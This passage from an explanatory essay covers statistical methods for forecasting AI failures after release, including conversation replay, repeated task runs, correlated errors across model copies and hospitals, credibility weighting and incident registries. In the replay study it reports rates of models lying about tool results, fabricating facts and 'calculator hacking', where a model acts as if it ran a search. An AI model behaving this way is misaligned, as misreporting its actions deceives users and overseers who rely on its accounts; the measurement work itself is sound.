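| New model | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The new model is better on both sets of notes, and the new ward's notes caused the increase. How much each change contributed depends on which one is calculated first. Changing the model first gives −0.5 for the model and +2.0 for the notes, while changing the notes first gives −1.0 for the model and +2.5 for the notes.

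Comparing two models by replay still requires many failures. If errors are independent, the gap between 2.5 and 2.0 failures per 1,000 drafts reaches two standard errors only after someone has checked about 72,000 drafts from each model, the number this hospital would produce in six years.

A large service has enough data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive GPT-5-series models. They cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replays and in real use after release. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, whose behaviour they predicted by replaying conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

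| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. It also predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, where the model does sums in its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search, but that rate tripled too. Across all 20 categories, replay was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, where a forecast is most useful.

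Williams and colleagues could also find out why predictions failed. They measured the effect of a change in use by running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. They measured flaws in the replay by comparing those replays with GPT-5.4's real replies. These flaws caused most of the largest errors. Without the flaws, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main flaw was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since corrected it.

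Old inputs were still surprisingly useful. The researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 of conversations with much earlier models. Predictions based on them were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

They also found that, for the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than it did from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but splitting a log at release dates may still not be enough to separate regimes.

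### Missing reactions and future inputs

Users will often write a different next message if they get a different reply, but a replay contains only the messages from the old conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, though these experiments were only preliminary. Over months, users may also bring different tasks to a better model.

Replaying a tool-using agent's history also requires outputs for its tool calls. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to supply them. A mock replay gives the new model the recorded outputs, but this stops working once the model makes a call that the old one never made. A live replay calls the real systems, which have changed since the original run.

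OpenAI's researchers had another language model simulate the missing outputs. When this simulator could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool calls and read-only network services, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these resources, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

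Operators can fill some of these gaps by testing on current traffic. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes shadow deployments, in which a new version processes live inputs but nobody receives its outputs, and canary releases, in which it serves a small share of users. A shadow deployment tests the new version on today's inputs but doesn't show how users react to it. A canary release also shows users' reactions, but it exposes some users to any new fault. Both methods are limited to current inputs, so they can't test the new version on next year's.

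A replay is still likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

### Running the same task again

A log usually contains each task once, so it can't show whether an agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks or has a 10% chance of failing each one. Retrying a failed task helps only in the second case.

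Repeated runs can distinguish the two agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Consistency was low for all of them, even with randomness set to zero wherever users could change it, and newer models were not reliably more consistent.

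Repeating a task does not add new tasks, however. With $T$ tasks and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. For models solving programming problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) puts the most that repetition could gain at a factor of between 1.05 and 1.71, depending on the model. It recommends two or three runs as a pilot, and warns against treating the runs as if they were separate problems.

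### A thousand copies of one model

A vendor can run a thousand copies of a model for a day and collect a thousand days of use. How much this is worth depends on the correlation $r$ between the failures of any two copies. The average of $n$ equally variable outcomes with that correlation has $1+(n-1)r$ times the variance it would have if they were independent, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

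With 1,000 copies and a correlation of $r = 0.05$ between them, the effective sample size is about 20. Using a million copies would barely increase it, because it cannot exceed $1/r$.

The right value of $r$ depends on what the vendor wants to estimate. If 1,000 copies of an unchanged model each draft a summary for a different patient, their errors may be almost independent, in which case the copies measure the model's current failure rate about as well as one copy writing 1,000 drafts. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives some support for this. Within one model, errors on different questions showed no detectable tendency to occur together, unless all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

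But if the vendor wants the average rate over many days, the copies are correlated, because a serving fault or a bad release affects all of them at once. If the daily rate $p$ varies around a mean $\bar p$, then

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

Suppose the mean is 2.5 failures per 1,000 requests and the standard deviation between days is also 2.5 per 1,000. Then $r$ is only 0.0025, but it limits the effective sample size from one day to about 400. Even ten million requests in one day estimate the long-run average no more precisely than about 400 independent requests, which would contain one failure on average.

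Failures are far more correlated when copies work on the same task. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studied pairs of agents over 18,000 missions, with the first agent handing its work to the second. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on about 36% of missions, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. The correlation was 0.916, so the two agents were equivalent to 1.04 independent ones.

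Some of that dependence comes from the handoff, since the second agent starts from whatever the first passes on. But changing the second agent's model reduced the dependence significantly in all six comparisons, so the shared model accounts for part of it. Using a model from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same developer, and also between accurate models. The correlation may therefore not weaken as models improve. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that different models can still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data.

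*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Those figures overstate how much the models share, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Even forecasters with nothing in common would have highly correlated errors on uncertain questions.

A vendor can't always determine from two copies' logs whether their failures are independent. Yao (2026), in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable*, proved that any test able to detect every form of dependence between two stationary ergodic records, given enough data, must fail on some independent pair. For that pair, the test's chance of a false alarm keeps returning to about one half or more, however long the records grow. Bhardwaj and colleagues could measure dependence because they ran thousands of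 separate missions instead of comparing two continuous logs.

### Records from other sites

Other deployments differ in their users and inputs, so they provide information that copies at one site cannot. Suppose a vendor has $m$ hospitals with $n$ drafts each. The variance of the average error rate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rate between hospitals and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single draft's outcome within a hospital. More drafts per hospital shrink only the second term.

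With the earlier mix of tidy and messy hospitals, $\tau$ is 4 per 1,000 and the mean is 5. The average over forty hospitals with 12,000 drafts each has a standard error of 0.64 per 1,000. Ten times as many drafts from the same hospitals would reduce it only to 0.63, but four times as many hospitals would halve it.

Even a perfect average says little about the next hospital, whose own rate will still differ from it by about 4 per 1,000. The best simple estimate for a new hospital combines the two sources, giving its own log a weight of

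$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

and the average of the other hospitals the rest. Insurers use this formula, which they call credibility, to set premiums for customers with short claims records. Here $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is about 310. All the other hospitals together are therefore worth about 310 of the new hospital's own drafts, or nine or ten days of use. If hospitals differed less, with $\tau$ at 1 per 1,000, the others would be worth about 5,000 drafts, or five months.

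The vendor has to estimate $\tau$ from a usually small number of sites. Waymo's record gives only five observations of how its crash rate varies between cities. The sites also have to be doing the same work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling scores from several tasks can mistake differences between the tasks for differences between the systems. A vendor would make the same mistake by comparing one hospital's discharge summaries with another's referral letters.

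### Borrowed losses and incident reports

When a system has no useful history anywhere, an operator can start from the losses of something similar, as insurers do with new risks. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls these "lookalike distributions". For an AI-driven warehouse robot, one could take the distribution of picking times for conventional robots and allow for occasional extreme failures:

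$$F_{\text{AI}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon\,F_{\text{extreme}}.$$

Experts choose $\varepsilon$, the probability of an extreme failure, and analysts revise it as data on the AI system arrive. Perrier demonstrates the approach on a simulated logistics chain.

This is a sensible way to begin, but the estimate can depend mostly on the guess about how often extreme errors occur. Suppose an ordinary error costs \$1,000 and an extreme one \$500,000. If one error in 1,000 is extreme, the average cost is about \$1,500. If one in 100 is, the average is about \$6,000. A log of 30 errors would contain no extreme one 97% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second, so it would be of little use for distinguishing the two cases.

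Borrowed distributions also tend to leave out shared faults. Different clerks make most of their mistakes independently, so an insurer covering 1,000 offices can expect high and low losses to average out. If all 1,000 offices use the same model and the correlation between any two offices' losses is 0.05, the total loss varies about as much, relative to its size, as it would with 20 independent offices.

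Perrier proposes modeling such dependence with copulas, formulas that link separate distributions into a joint one. But Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that when a fitted dependence model has the wrong form, more data can make its reliability guarantee worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

Public incident registries can't supply the missing frequencies, because they rarely record how much the systems were used. When reports double in a year and the chance that a failure gets reported stays the same, the failure rate has fallen by a third if use tripled, but risen by a third if use grew by only half.

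Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives only to classify causes, and ask registries to publish the number of deployed systems, task-hours or tool calls. Even a rough figure would help. If a vendor disclosed that a product had handled at most 50 million requests, 25 confirmed serious failures would imply an average of at least one serious failure per two million requests, even if others went unreported.
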